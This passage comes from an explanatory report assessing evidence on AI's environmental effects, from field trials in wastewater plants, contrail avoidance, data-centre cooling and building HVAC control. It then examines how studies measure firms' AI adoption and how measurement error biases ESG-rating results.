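Managers who volunteer for AI may be more willing to let it run, so plants that join less willingly could save less. All the plants belong to one operator and use one supplier's system. Only two serve fewer than the equivalent of 2,000 people, although about 80% of French plants are that small. The main estimate covers only the first ten weeks after AI takes control. However, the standard regression includes more than two years of data for some plants and gives a 4.6% saving in the first wave, so the benefit shows no sign of disappearing quickly.

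The study's most important gap for the climate may be the nitrous oxide and methane that plants release directly from the water. Abitbol and colleagues calculated emissions by multiplying electricity use by the grid's emissions per kWh, which leaves these gases out. Bacteria produce nitrous oxide as they turn nitrate into nitrogen gas, and the AI system changes the oxygen conditions in which they do this. Over a century, a kilogram of nitrous oxide causes about as much warming as 273 kg of CO2. An extra 4.3 kg a year would therefore cancel a plant's entire CO2 saving, and a cut of the same size would double it. Purecontrol advertises lower nitrous oxide emissions, but the researchers did not measure them.

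They suggest that similar systems could save energy in industrial drying and in galvanising steel, for which Purecontrol has already developed products. Those processes are more like the tile factory's kilns, but the wastewater results can't show how much energy the systems would save in them. A kiln may have a smaller safety margin, and its owner could also expand production.

### Flights that avoid contrails

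A trial by American Airlines, Google and partners has a stronger design, because the researchers assigned AI at random. The trial targeted contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft and trap heat, especially at night. A machine learning model trained on satellite images predicts where contrails will form, and flight-planning software uses the forecast to suggest a different route or altitude.

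In *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026) report on 17 weeks of flights from the US to Europe between January and May 2025. Every two to three weeks, they randomly assigned each of up to 28 routes to the treatment or control group. Only flights with a large forecast contrail impact counted. In the treatment group, the dispatchers who plan flights saw a contrail-avoiding plan next to the normal ones and could choose any of them. After the trial, an algorithm matched contrails in satellite images to individual flights.

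Contrail length per kilometre flown was 11.6% lower across the 1,232 treatment flights than across the 1,172 control flights, with a 95% range of 2.1% to 20.3%. Dispatchers chose the contrail-avoiding plan for only 190 of the treatment flights, and 112 of those flew it as planned. On those 112 flights, contrail length per kilometre was 62% lower than in the control group.

The 62% figure no longer comes from a purely random comparison, because dispatchers said they used the plans less when they were busy or expected turbulence, and bad weather may itself affect contrails. Sankar and colleagues therefore also compared the 112 flights with the routes they would probably have flown otherwise. The forecast reduction in that comparison was 49%.

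The 11.6% figure, however, looks too high for so few participating flights. Contrails fell by 29.5% on the 190 flights with a contrail-avoiding plan, including those that did not follow it fully. These flights made up 15.4% of the treatment group, so they would lower the group's total by only about 4.5%. The rest of the 11.6% probably reflects chance or differences between routes. A true effect of about 5% would be well within the trial's margin of error.

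Avoiding contrails can burn more fuel, but the 112 flights used almost exactly as much per kilometre as the control group. The margin of error was about 1.2% in either direction, so a small increase in fuel use remains possible. The satellites measured the contrails, and Sankar and colleagues estimated the warming from average conditions. An airline's Scope 1 accounts would not show the benefit, because contrails are not a greenhouse gas.

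A smaller test in 2023 had already found a 54% reduction across 70 flights, according to The Business Travel Magazine. The main new lesson of the 2025 trial is that an airline's staff rarely use such plans in normal operations. Some of the reasons are fixable. For example, the planning software's tools for the organised North Atlantic flight tracks did not work with the contrail plans, and dispatchers had no side view to show why a plan changed altitude. A £5 million British programme, Operation Blue Skies, will test AI-based avoidance across a whole section of North Atlantic airspace over two winters, according to the UK's Aerospace Technology Institute.

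### Cooling data centres

Google reported in 2016 that AI recommendations had cut the energy it used for cooling by 40%. Other researchers later criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). Testing is difficult because a controller that learns by trial and error could overheat the servers. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a controller in a simulator to avoid this risk.

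Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI cooling controller on past operating data and tested it for more than 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The AI controlled the fans and cold-water valves in the air-cooling units, generally slowing the fans and opening the valves slightly more. Slowing the fans saves electricity because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower takes 27% less power.

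Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14–21% "in the DC cooling system", but they measured only the air-cooling units. The units' electricity use fell from 4.4% to 3.4% of the servers' use in one room and from 6.0% to 4.9% in the other, so the saving was only about 1% of the servers' electricity. The measurements also leave out the chillers that supply the cold water. Opening the valves wider may make the chillers use more electricity, which would offset some of the saving.

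The comparison is also weaker than in the wastewater study. The researchers selected periods with similar server loads but did not randomise them. Tests within one week in May found savings of 14–18%. The largest savings, 20–21%, come from comparing two days of normal control in May with periods in October and November when AI controlled every unit. Outdoor conditions or the state of the equipment may have changed in between.

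### Heating and cooling buildings

Studies of buildings can have the same boundary problem. Researchers often test an advanced controller in a few rooms and report the energy saved there. But if the controller lets those rooms cool down in winter, heat flows in from the rooms next door, whose heating then uses more energy.

Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulate such a demonstration in a small building during five cold days in Indiana. The controller uses forecasts to manage a quarter of the floor area, while the rest stays under normal control.

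| Heating cost over five days | Normal control | Advanced control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled quarter | $10.17 | $8.34 | −$1.83 |
| Rest of the building | $30.49 | $31.70 | +$1.21 |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | −$0.62 |

The controlled area appears to save 18%, but the building as a whole saves only 1.5%. The apparent dollar saving is about three times the real one because heat passes twice as easily through the inner walls as through the outer ones. In a room with no walls, floor or roof exposed to the outside, a steady energy saving of this kind would not be real at all. Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, only 34 reported tests that controlled a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly corrected for heat from neighbouring rooms.

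Those papers are among the 104 that Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, which also covers homes. The reviewers judged that 71% of the field tests used methods that could give unreliable results. In the rest, cost savings averaged 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes, with longer tests given more weight.

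These averages are only partly about AI. Most of the tests used model predictive control, which forecasts how a building will respond and uses the forecast to plan heating or cooling. Two-thirds of the papers on this method used simple linear models of the building, which many people wouldn't call AI. Only 20 of the 154 commercial tests used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a control strategy from data or simulation. The averages also describe costs, which a building can cut without saving energy by shifting its use to cheaper hours. About a fifth of the commercial tests had electricity prices that varied over time.

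Individual buildings can save much more energy. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* reports 45% energy savings in one large office building, in a project that ran from 2020 to 2025. The size of the savings may depend on how badly the old controls worked, just as the wastewater savings depended on how efficient a plant already was.

It is often unclear whether the savings justify the expense. Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed reported the costs of installing, running and maintaining the controls or discussed related difficulties. *Commercial building HVAC demand flexibility with model predictive control* (2025) also finds too few demonstrations to judge easily whether a given building would recover its costs.

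## How researchers decide which firms have adopted AI

Veolia's records show the hours when AI controlled each wastewater plant. Researchers who compare thousands of firms lack such records, so they infer adoption from annual reports, patents, staff records, robot counts or surveys. These sources often give conflicting results for the same firm.

Suppose the tile maker bought its kiln system from a software supplier, while a rival tile maker has only announced that it plans to use AI. Each measure would usually classify the three companies like this:

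| Measure | Tile maker that bought the system | Rival that only plans to use AI | Supplier that built the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in annual reports | only if its report mentions AI | adopter | adopter |
| Language model that reads reports | only if its report describes the system | not an adopter, if the model reads correctly | adopter |
| AI patents | not an adopter | not an adopter | adopter, if it patents its work |
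| AI-skilled staff | not an adopter | not an adopter | adopter |
| Industrial robots | not an adopter | not an adopter | not an adopter |
| Official survey | adopter | not an adopter | adopter, if it uses AI itself |

Only the survey reliably identifies the tile maker, the one company whose kilns use less energy because of AI.

### Counting words in annual reports

The easiest method is to search company reports for a list of terms. Researchers can measure adoption by the number of hits or treat any hit as adoption. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of generative AI in American banks, does both. Its list includes "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but also "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor", so a bank that only moved its paper forms online could count as a user of generative AI.

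A keyword search also can't distinguish AI in use from a plan, a risk warning or a remark about the industry. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) examined 26,279 passages about AI in American filings from 2017 to 2025, all from companies that had belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large listed firms, at some point in that period. In 2017–2022, 26% of the passages described a specific use of AI already in place at the company, and in 2023–2025 the share fell to 13%. AI passages per filing rose 6.3-fold between the two periods, while passages about actual use rose 3.3-fold. Most of the passages that didn't describe actual use were general statements, not plans or pilot projects.

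AI use would have appeared to grow about twice as fast in a keyword count as in companies' own descriptions of that use. Year fixed effects remove the average increase in how much firms talk about AI, but not the differences between firms in the size of that increase.

One remedy is to have people read what a keyword search finds. In *How does artificial intelligence change carbon emission intensity?*, Wu and Zhou (2025) searched the annual reports of Chinese listed companies from 2010 to 2021 for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "intelligent manufacturing". Two reviewers then independently judged whether each company had actually used AI, and a third could settle disagreements. The reviewers counted AI as adopted in 23% of firm-years (a firm-year is one firm in one year).

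Wu and Zhou count a firm as an adopter in every year after it first uses AI. This is sensible, because a company may stop mentioning a system that it still runs. But a firm wrongly classified as an adopter then keeps that label until the end of the sample, as does a firm that stops using AI.

### Language models that classify sentences

In *Artificial intelligence adoption and corporate ESG performance: evidence from a refined large language model*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to read and classify sentences. They first trained it further on annual reports from 2007 and 2008 to teach it business vocabulary from before the study period. They then trained it on more than 38,000 sentences they had labelled by hand. "Applied" sentences describe technology that the firm already uses, such as cameras that inspect tiles. "Planned"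 sentences describe intentions, and "General Mention" sentences cover industry trends and definitions.

The model classified sentences from the management discussion in Chinese listed companies' reports for 2009 to 2022. A firm counted as an adopter in a given year if the model labeled at least one sentence in that year's report "Applied."

To test the model, Shen and colleagues chose 500 sentences in which real use of AI was hard to distinguish from rhetoric. They report that the model's precision, the share of its "Applied" labels that were correct, was significantly higher than that of other models. However, they don't give the figure or say how many real uses the model missed. They also don't compare their measure with a keyword count, so it is unclear how much difference the extra work made.

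A comparison with Wu and Zhou suggests that Shen and colleagues use a loose measure of adoption. Shen and colleagues classify 69% of firm-years as adoption, three times Wu and Zhou's share. They find that more than 80% of listed companies had adopted AI in 2022, whereas Wu and Zhou found that nearly half had in 2021. The two samples differ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

The one-sentence rule may be part of the reason. Suppose the model wrongly applies the "Applied" label to 1% of sentences that describe no actual use, and that its errors are independent. A firm with five such sentences has a 5% chance of being wrongly counted as an adopter, but a firm with 50 has a 39% chance. Firms that write a lot about AI would therefore still be more likely to be counted as adopters without using it, which the labels are meant to prevent. The rule also gives a single minor use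 the same weight as AI control of a whole factory.

Karasan used a much smaller model from the same family and checked it more fully, comparing its results with 1,000 passages that a person had annotated. When the model labelled a passage as describing real use, it was right 81% of the time, but it found only 57% of the passages that described it. Correcting for both errors raised the estimated share of such passages from 11.6% to 16.5%. The 81% and 57% figures are probably too high, because Karasan also used the 1,000 passages to refine the model's instructions.

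Researchers can also score adoption on a scale instead of labeling firms yes or no. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to score companies' annual reports from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI is central to the business). Best Buy, an electronics retailer, scored 2 for 2024 after mentioning that it trained employees in AI. The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025.

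In some heavily polluting industries, the score a researcher chooses as the cutoff for adoption greatly changes how many firms count as adopters. No materials company in the index scored 4 or 5 in 2025, but 37% scored 3. Among utilities, 3% scored 4 and 35% scored 3. A score of 4 requires the company to state that it expects a financial benefit, so a cement maker that runs its kilns with AI but doesn't mention the savings would score only 3.

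Yu and colleagues' industry averages have a correlation of 0.76 with the Census Bureau's survey and 0.87 with the share of businesses that buy AI through Ramp, a company-card provider. These results suggest that the scores rank industries sensibly. A panel study with firm fixed effects has to identify which firms adopted AI and in which year, which is harder.

Classifying adoption in more detail does not guarantee a better measure. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* found that a measure with several stages of adoption fitted the firms used to build it better than raw keywords did, but was no better at predicting for other firms.

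### Patents, staff and robots

Some researchers count a firm's AI patents and take the logarithm of the count plus one. A firm with no patents scores 0, a firm with one scores 0.69 and a firm with ten scores 2.40, so a few firms with many patents don't dominate the results. But this measures invention rather than use. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Firms' Technology Use with Employees' Job Data*, suggest patents as a measure for firms that produce innovations. If Purecontrol patented its control method, it would score above zero, but using the method would not raise Veolia's score. Patents cause a further problem when the outcome is green innovation, because a patent for an energy-saving algorithm can count as both AI and green.

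Staff records come closer to actual use. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, built their measure for American listed companies in three steps:

1. They took about 15,000 skills from job postings and calculated how often each appeared alongside a core AI skill, such as machine learning or computer vision. For TensorFlow, a machine learning tool, the figure was 90%. For Microsoft Office it was 0.3%.
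2. They searched employees' résumés for the terms most closely tied to AI. Anyone with such a term in a job title, job description, or a patent, publication or award from that job counted as an AI worker.
3. They divided the number of AI workers by the firm's total staff.

Another version of the measure uses only job postings. Unlike postings, résumés show whom a firm hired, including people who joined through an acquisition, as Fedyk (2024) notes in *AI, Firms, and Workers*. A firm also can't raise a résumé-based score by adding a paragraph about AI to its annual report.

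This measure can miss firms that use AI without employing anyone who builds it. The tile maker pays a supplier, so its kiln operators' résumés may never mention machine learning. Firms commonly buy AI this way. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 183 American finance chiefs in *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"*. Large firms expected 54% of their 2026 AI spending to go on subscriptions, services and training, and 31% on developing their own systems. For small firms, the figures were 65% and 24%.

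Babina and colleagues tested whether this problem affected their results by adding data on AI software from outside suppliers, and the results barely changed. But their data stop in 2018, before companies could subscribe to today's chatbots. The increases in AI hiring were also small. AI workers' share of staff rose by less than 0.1 percentage points on average between 2010 and 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023). That is less than one extra AI worker per 1,000 employees, so a few misread résumés could noticeably change a firm's score.

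Records of installed software can show which firms have bought AI. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) date adoption from the installation of AI products. Their data source tracks individual business sites and covers about 90% of the world's IT purchasing, according to their slides, *AI, Productivity, Innovation* (2026). But an installed product may go unused, as AI often did at Veolia's plants.

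Other studies use industrial robots as a stand-in for AI, but they are a poor one because a conventional welding robot repeats a programmed movement and learns nothing, while the tile maker's forecasting system involves no robot. The two kinds of investment also behave differently. Babina and colleagues found that firms that hired more AI workers became more sensitive to stock market swings, but found no such pattern for robotics.

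How researchers measure AI adoption can change the environmental result. Wu and Zhou cite regional research that used robots as the measure and found that AI was associated with lower carbon intensity. Research that used AI publications found that electricity use and emissions rose at first and fell later.

### Asking firms directly

Official surveys can count AI that firms buy, and firms have little reason to exaggerate their use of AI because their answers are confidential. But the person who fills in the form may not know that the firm's accounting or maintenance software contains AI.

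Most surveys also collect too little detail for environmental research. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of adoption studies, notes that the Census Bureau's latest AI supplement covers business functions but not objectives. The supplement can show that a firm uses AI in production, but not whether it does so to save energy or to produce more. The review reports that 57% of American adopters use AI in three or fewer functions, so a firm that reports using AI often uses it in only a small part of its business.

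To study emissions, a researcher must also link firms' survey answers to environmental data. This is difficult for outsiders because statistical offices keep individual answers confidential. He and Yang avoided the problem by using industry averages.

### How random errors shrink an effect

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 otherwise identical firms, 200 use AI in the first year and another 100 adopt it in the second. Adoption cuts a firm's emission intensity by 6%. The researcher's measure gets each firm's AI status wrong 10% of the time, at random and separately in each year.

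In the second year, the measure labels 340 firms as adopters. These are 270 of the 300 real adopters and 70 of the 700 other firms, so 79.4% of the firms labeled as adopters are real ones. Of the remaining 660 firms, 30 (4.5%) are real adopters. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 6% × (0.794 − 0.045), or 4.5%, which is a quarter smaller than the true effect of 6%.

A panel study with firm fixed effects does worse, because it relies on changes in the label:

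| True status | Firms | Labelled as adopting in year 2 | Labelled as non-adopters in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in year 2 | 100 | 81 | 9 |
| Never used AI | 700 | 63 | 567 |
| Used AI in both years | 200 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 162 | 578 |

Only half of the 162 apparent new adopters adopted AI that year. Comparing all 162 with the 578 apparent non-adopters, 9 of which did adopt it, gives an effect of 6% × (81/162 − 9/578), or 2.9%. With the same 10% error rate, the estimate is now only about half the true effect. A panel study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that AI has none, unless its measure of adoption is very accurate.

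Measurement error can't explain every odd result, though. In Shen and colleagues' main estimate, adoption raises a firm's ESG rating by 0.033 grades on a nine-grade scale. When they used adoption by other firms in the same industry as an instrumental variable, the estimate rose to 1.26 grades. They suggest measurement error as one possible reason for the gap. If it were the only reason, the main estimate would be 97% too low, and their measure of adoption would be almost useless.

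### How exaggeration can create an effect

Some companies have made false claims about AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay a combined $400,000. The SEC found that Delphia had claimed to use AI to analyse its clients' data when it did not. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had said its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human help.

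Enforcement cases can't show how common exaggeration is, but Karasan cites two studies that compared companies' statements about AI with their AI hiring or investment. Both found gaps between what companies said and what they did.

Exaggerated claims of AI use bias a study's results most when the same firms also promote their green credentials. Suppose AI has no effect on ESG ratings. Of 1,000 firms, 100 start using AI and say so. As part of a publicity campaign, another 100 falsely claim to use AI and publish more about their environmental work, which raises their ratings by one grade. The 200 apparent adopters gain half a grade on average, and the other 800 firms gain nothing. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that AI raises ratings by half a grade.

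Firm fixed effects would not remove this error, because the campaign is a change within the firm. A larger sample would only make the false result look more certain. Very few such firms could produce a small effect. If a campaign adds one grade, Shen and colleagues' main estimate of 0.033 would appear if only one in 30 apparent adopters had run one. This may not have happened, but it is hard to rule out with their data.

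The risk is much lower when the outcome is measured by a meter, because publicity doesn't change how much electricity a kiln uses. False claims of AI adoption would then mostly pull the estimate toward zero, as random errors do.

### What older samples can tell about newer AI

Babina and colleagues' staffing data end in 2018, Wu and Zhou's sample in 2021 and Shen and colleagues' in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so these samples contain almost no generative AI and practically no agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The samples mainly cover older uses of AI, such as forecasting, image recognition and process control. Factories still use AI in these ways, and Veolia's system is one example, so the studies remain relevant to that kind of AI, though not to chatbots or agents.

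Extending a sample to 2023 captures little additional AI use. In Karasan's data, AI passages per filing rose by 61% that year, but passages about actual use stayed at about 9 per 100 filings. That figure rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. A keyword study that ends in 2023 would therefore count many firms as new adopters that year, even though companies reported hardly any more use.

Old keyword lists can still find newer AI, but they can't tell it apart from the older kind. When Karasan removed terms such as "generative AI" and "large language model" from the list, the search found 96% of the same passages, because most also contained a more general term. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which analyses annual reports, sorts adoption into traditional AI, language models and agents, with a separate label for descriptions too vague to classify. Environmental studies would need a similar split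 to separate AI that controls kilns from chatbots. They would also have to wait for outcome data, since a company that first used agents in mid-2025 will not publish emissions for a full calendar year of use until 2027.

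## Studies that use ESG ratings as the outcome

Several panel studies find that Chinese listed companies get slightly better ESG ratings after they adopt AI. The two studies that best measure firms' own adoption estimate the gain at about one-thirtieth of a standard deviation in ratings. A study of US-listed companies that invest in climate-related technology finds no clear environmental improvement on average, although very little of that technology is AI.

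### How large the gains are in China

The three studies in the table below use ratings from Huazheng, a Chinese agency that gives each company a grade from C to AAA and a numerical score. Shen and colleagues, who used a language model to find sentences describing AI in use, converted the grades to numbers from 1 to 9. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Corporate ESG Performance?* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the scores of 1,774 firms and counted a firm as an adopter from the first year its annual report described a substantive use or strategic deployment of AI.

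In *Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance*, Xie, Luo and Tan (2025) used difference-in-differences to compare firms in places the Chinese government had named AI pilot zones, such as Shenzhen in 2019 and Beijing in 2021, with firms elsewhere. They did not measure firms' own use of AI.

| | Shen and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
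| Period | 2009–2022 | 2012–2023 | 2011–2022 |
| Firm-years | 22,931 | 21,288 | 18,667 |
| What changes | firm adopts AI | firm adopts AI | firm's area becomes a pilot zone |
| Huazheng measure | grade (1–9) | score | score |
| Range in the sample | 1 to 8 | 39 to 93 | 39 to 93 |
| Standard deviation | 1.03 | 5.84 | 5.60 |
| Estimated gain | 0.033 | 0.206 | 0.569 |
| 95% range | 0.004 to 0.062 | 0.01 to 0.40 | 0.19 to 0.94 |
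| Gain as a share of the sample's range | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Gain as a share of the standard deviation | 3.2% | 3.5% | 10.2% |

These effects are small. If scores follow a normal distribution, Ren and colleagues' estimate would move a firm in the middle of the ranking past about 14 of every 1,000 others. In Shen and colleagues' regression, adopting AI has the same effect on a firm's grade as a 10% increase in its total assets.

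In two studies, about four-fifths of the raw ESG rating gap between AI adopters and other firms disappears after adding fixed effects and controls, partly because large firms get better ratings and are more likely to adopt AI. In Ren and colleagues' sample, adopters score 0.95 points higher on average, but the gap falls to 0.206 points after fixed effects and controls for size, debt, profit and ownership. Shen and colleagues' estimate also falls, from 0.196 to 0.033 grades.

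Ren and colleagues also tried a difference-in-differences method that, like the main method in the wastewater study, avoids using earlier adopters as the comparison group. It gives gains of 0.30 to 0.63 points, depending on how they average the results across years and groups of adopters. The main estimate may therefore be too low, but even a gain of 0.63 points is modest, at 11% of a standard deviation.

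They then tested whether empty talk about AI explained the higher ratings. Under a stricter definition, a firm counted as an adopter only if its accounts also showed more AI investment than a set share of firms in its industry that year. With cutoffs at 30%, 40% and 50%, the gains were 0.168, 0.264 and 0.204 points. This makes it less likely that talk alone raised the ratings. But the investment data cover only spending that firms record as assets, so a firm that rents its AI system could be counted as a non-adopter.

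The pilot-zone estimate is harder to interpret. If adopting AI raises a firm's score by 0.206 points and a pilot zone affects ratings only by encouraging adoption, the zone would raise the average score by only 0.206 points even if it led every firm there to adopt AI. Xie and colleagues' estimate is nearly three times as large. The zones may also bring subsidies, easier finance or more official attention, any of which could improve a rating. Or the difference could be due to random error, since the two 95% ranges overlap.

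Xie and colleagues' estimate also increases tenfold, to 5.5 points, or about one standard deviation, when they add controls for each area's characteristics before it became a zone, such as its number of AI companies. An increase this large is a better reason to doubt that the method reliably measures the size of the effect than to trust their conclusion, although they treat it as further support.

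Two other Chinese panels also give positive results. Tian and colleagues find that AI significantly improves ESG performance. *How Does Digital Innovation Drive Corporate Sustainability?*, a literature review, lists the other result, from 22,953 firm-years between 2011 and 2023. The studies cover many of the same companies in the same years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The result doesn't depend entirely on one agency's ratings, though. Using Bloomberg's ESG scores, which cover fewer than half of the observations, Ren and colleagues find a gain of 0.41 points and Xie and colleagues find a gain of 0.89 points.

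### Environmental scores

The environmental score is more relevant here than the total. Ren and colleagues estimate the three parts separately:

| Huazheng score | Estimated gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.57 |
| Social | 0.12 | −0.17 to 0.41 |
| Governance | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.70 |

The environmental gain is the most certain of the three. It would be about 6% of a standard deviation if environmental scores varied as much as total scores. The true share is probably smaller, because environmental scores probably vary more than total scores, since combining three scores tends to even out their differences.

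Ren and colleagues suggest that firms mainly use AI for internal efficiency and compliance, which would explain why the social score doesn't improve significantly. However, the environmental and social estimates differ by 0.21 points, with a margin of error of nearly 0.4 if their errors are independent, so the data don't show that AI helps one score more than the other.

The other studies provide less evidence about the environment. Shen and colleagues analyse only the total ESG rating. Xie and colleagues describe the benefits as strongest for environmental and governance scores, but the environmental figures they discuss measure the effects of easier finance, green patents and disclosure, not how much the environmental score changed when an area became a pilot zone.

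### Which firms gain

The studies disagree about which companies benefit. Shen and colleagues find a significant gain only in technology-intensive firms, and argue that these firms have the engineers and data to use AI well. Ren and colleagues find a gain of 0.45 points outside high-tech industries and none within them. They argue that firms with less technology have more room to improve. Since both explanations are plausible, neither should be treated as confirmed.

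The studies also disagree about firms with a lot of physical capital. Tian and colleagues report stronger effects in asset-intensive industries, while Shen and colleagues find no significant effect in capital-intensive ones. Different definitions may partly explain this. For example, Shen and colleagues group firms using the Chinese securities regulator's industry list, whereas Ren and colleagues use an international classification based on research spending. Splitting a sample also makes each estimate less certain, and an average effect this small can easily fail to show up in one group by chance.

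The most important comparison for the environment is between heavy polluters and other firms. Ren and colleagues estimate a gain in total ESG score of 0.58 points for heavy polluters and an insignificant 0.13 points for other firms. The gain for heavy polluters is about 10% of the full sample's standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 1.12 points. Ren and colleagues suggest it is larger because regulators and the public put more pressure on polluting firms to use AI for monitoring and cutting emissions. But a higher total score could reflect lower emissions, better governance or both.

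### When few investors are watching

Wu and Ivashkovskaya (2026), in *AI-Driven Corporate Sustainability*, also find that AI improves ESG performance on average among Chinese listed companies, using data from 2013 to 2022. But the benefit appears only above a certain level of investor attention, below which AI adoption is associated with worse ESG performance. Wu and Ivashkovskaya suggest that without public scrutiny, firms may use AI to become more efficient even when this makes them less sustainable.

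This fits Bohnsack and colleagues' argument that AI's effect depends on how managers choose to use it. Relatedly, Xie and colleagues find that the pilot zones raised ratings more at companies that get more media attention.

However, investor attention can also change what a firm publishes. By June 2024, only 38.9% of companies on China's main domestic stock market had issued an ESG report, according to Wu and Ivashkovskaya. A closely watched company might use AI to collect data for its first report and get a better rating without changing its operations. Wu and Ivashkovskaya measure AI adoption by how often annual reports use AI-related words, and investor attention may inflate this measure too by encouraging firms to write more about AI.

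They also find that AI mainly improves the environmental score in state-owned firms and the social and governance scores in other firms. Ren and colleagues find almost no gain in the total ESG score for firms that are not state-owned. Wu and Ivashkovskaya find that stricter environmental regulation strengthens AI's effect on environmental and governance scores, but not on social scores.

### Climate technology at US-listed companies

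Cao, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Do AI and Emerging Technologies Shape Climate Investment?*, studied press releases instead of annual reports. They collected 8,194 climate-related releases by US-listed companies from 2010 to 2021 and classed 1,885 of them, or 23%, as investments in new technology. Their counts are inconsistent. The share-price regressions use 11,935 releases, and one passage gives 8,194 as the number of firms rather than releases.

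A program identified the technology investments by searching for grammatical links between an investment word and a technology word, as in "developing a carbon-free generator". Cao and colleagues then separated digital and other general-purpose infrastructure from specialised environmental technology. The infrastructure group has 1,298 releases, of which 914 concern general IT and 89 concern AI, machine learning or analytics. The environmental group has 470, mostly about alternative energy and chemicals. AI therefore accounts for about 5% of the releases in the two groups, so the results provide little evidence about AI on its own.

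A press release also records what a company announced, which may differ from what it achieved. One example Cao and colleagues give is a Microsoft project in an office tower with 900 sensors for lighting, air quality and temperature. They describe it as saving up to 25% of energy, but the release presents this as a possible future saving, based on experience at Microsoft's headquarters.

Over four trading days, from the day before a technology announcement to two days after it, the companies' shares rose by 0.92 percentage points more than a standard market model predicted. With controls for the company, industry and date, the rise was 0.56 points larger than for other climate announcements. This extra gain was 0.66 points for digital infrastructure and a statistically insignificant 0.31 points for environmental technology. The gap between those two figures is also within the margin of error,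 so investors may not have preferred one to the other. Share prices showed no significant further movement over the next six months.

Cao and colleagues measured environmental results using the climate score from MSCI, a large rating agency, and the number of climate-related incidents recorded by RepRisk, a company that tracks negative news and regulatory reports about firms. They also used a language model to judge whether each announcement concerned the company's core business, as described in its annual report. The table compares technology announcements with other climate announcements. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

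| Outcome | Digital infrastructure | Environmental technology | Environmental technology, core business | Environmental technology, outside core business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCI score after one year | −0.08 | +0.11 | +0.15 | +0.06 |
| MSCI score after two years | −0.04 | +0.19* | +0.34* | +0.08 |
| Incidents within one year | −4% | 0% | −19%* | +3% |
| Incidents within three years | −4% | 0% | −19%* | +4% |

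Cao and colleagues conclude that neither environmental technology nor digital infrastructure improves environmental performance on average. For environmental technology, the MSCI score rises after two years by 0.19 points, from an average of about 7.3. They give this less weight because a rating may reflect better disclosure or a better image, and the number of incidents doesn't fall. For digital infrastructure, the margin of error ranges from roughly 9% fewer incidents to 2% more in the first year.

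Results are better when environmental technology serves the core business, as when a gas supplier starts selling hydrogen made with clean electricity. The MSCI score rises by 0.34 points after two years, incidents fall by about a fifth, and the share-price gain is 1.06 percentage points larger than for other core-business climate announcements. Cao and colleagues argue that many of the other investments are too small or too far from the main business to matter. A retailer can put solar panels on one store, for example, without much effect on its total emissions.

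This result calls for caution. A utility that invests in wind power may also be closing coal plants, and the closures could account for the drop in incidents. Cao and colleagues also introduced the core-business test after an exploratory look at oil and gas producers and utilities, where clean energy is close to the main business. In those industries, the number of incidents barely changed and the rise in MSCI scores was not statistically significant, although the researchers say the exploratory results showed that investments close to the main business create value.

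The core-business result also applies only to environmental technology. Cao and colleagues did not divide digital infrastructure in the same way, because they assumed that it serves all of a company's operations. That assumption is doubtful for AI, since a system that controls a tile maker's kiln is much closer to the company's core business than one that writes its advertisements.

### Why the results differ

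The difference in study periods probably explains little of the contrast between the two countries. The US data run from 2010 to 2021 and the Chinese data from 2009 to 2023, so both mostly predate generative AI.

Differences between the countries could matter more. Most Chinese companies had published no ESG report by mid-2024, so an AI system that helped a firm gather and publish data could have noticeably raised its rating. American companies that already published more would have had less to gain. Xie and colleagues also warn that government policy strongly influences ESG practices at Chinese listed firms, so it is risky to apply their results elsewhere.

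In the US sample, environmental technology seems, on average, to improve MSCI's score but not to reduce the number of incidents. The main Chinese estimates use ratings, so they can't show whether a similar gap exists in China. Incident counts also miss some environmental harm, because a factory that wastes electricity may never appear in the news.

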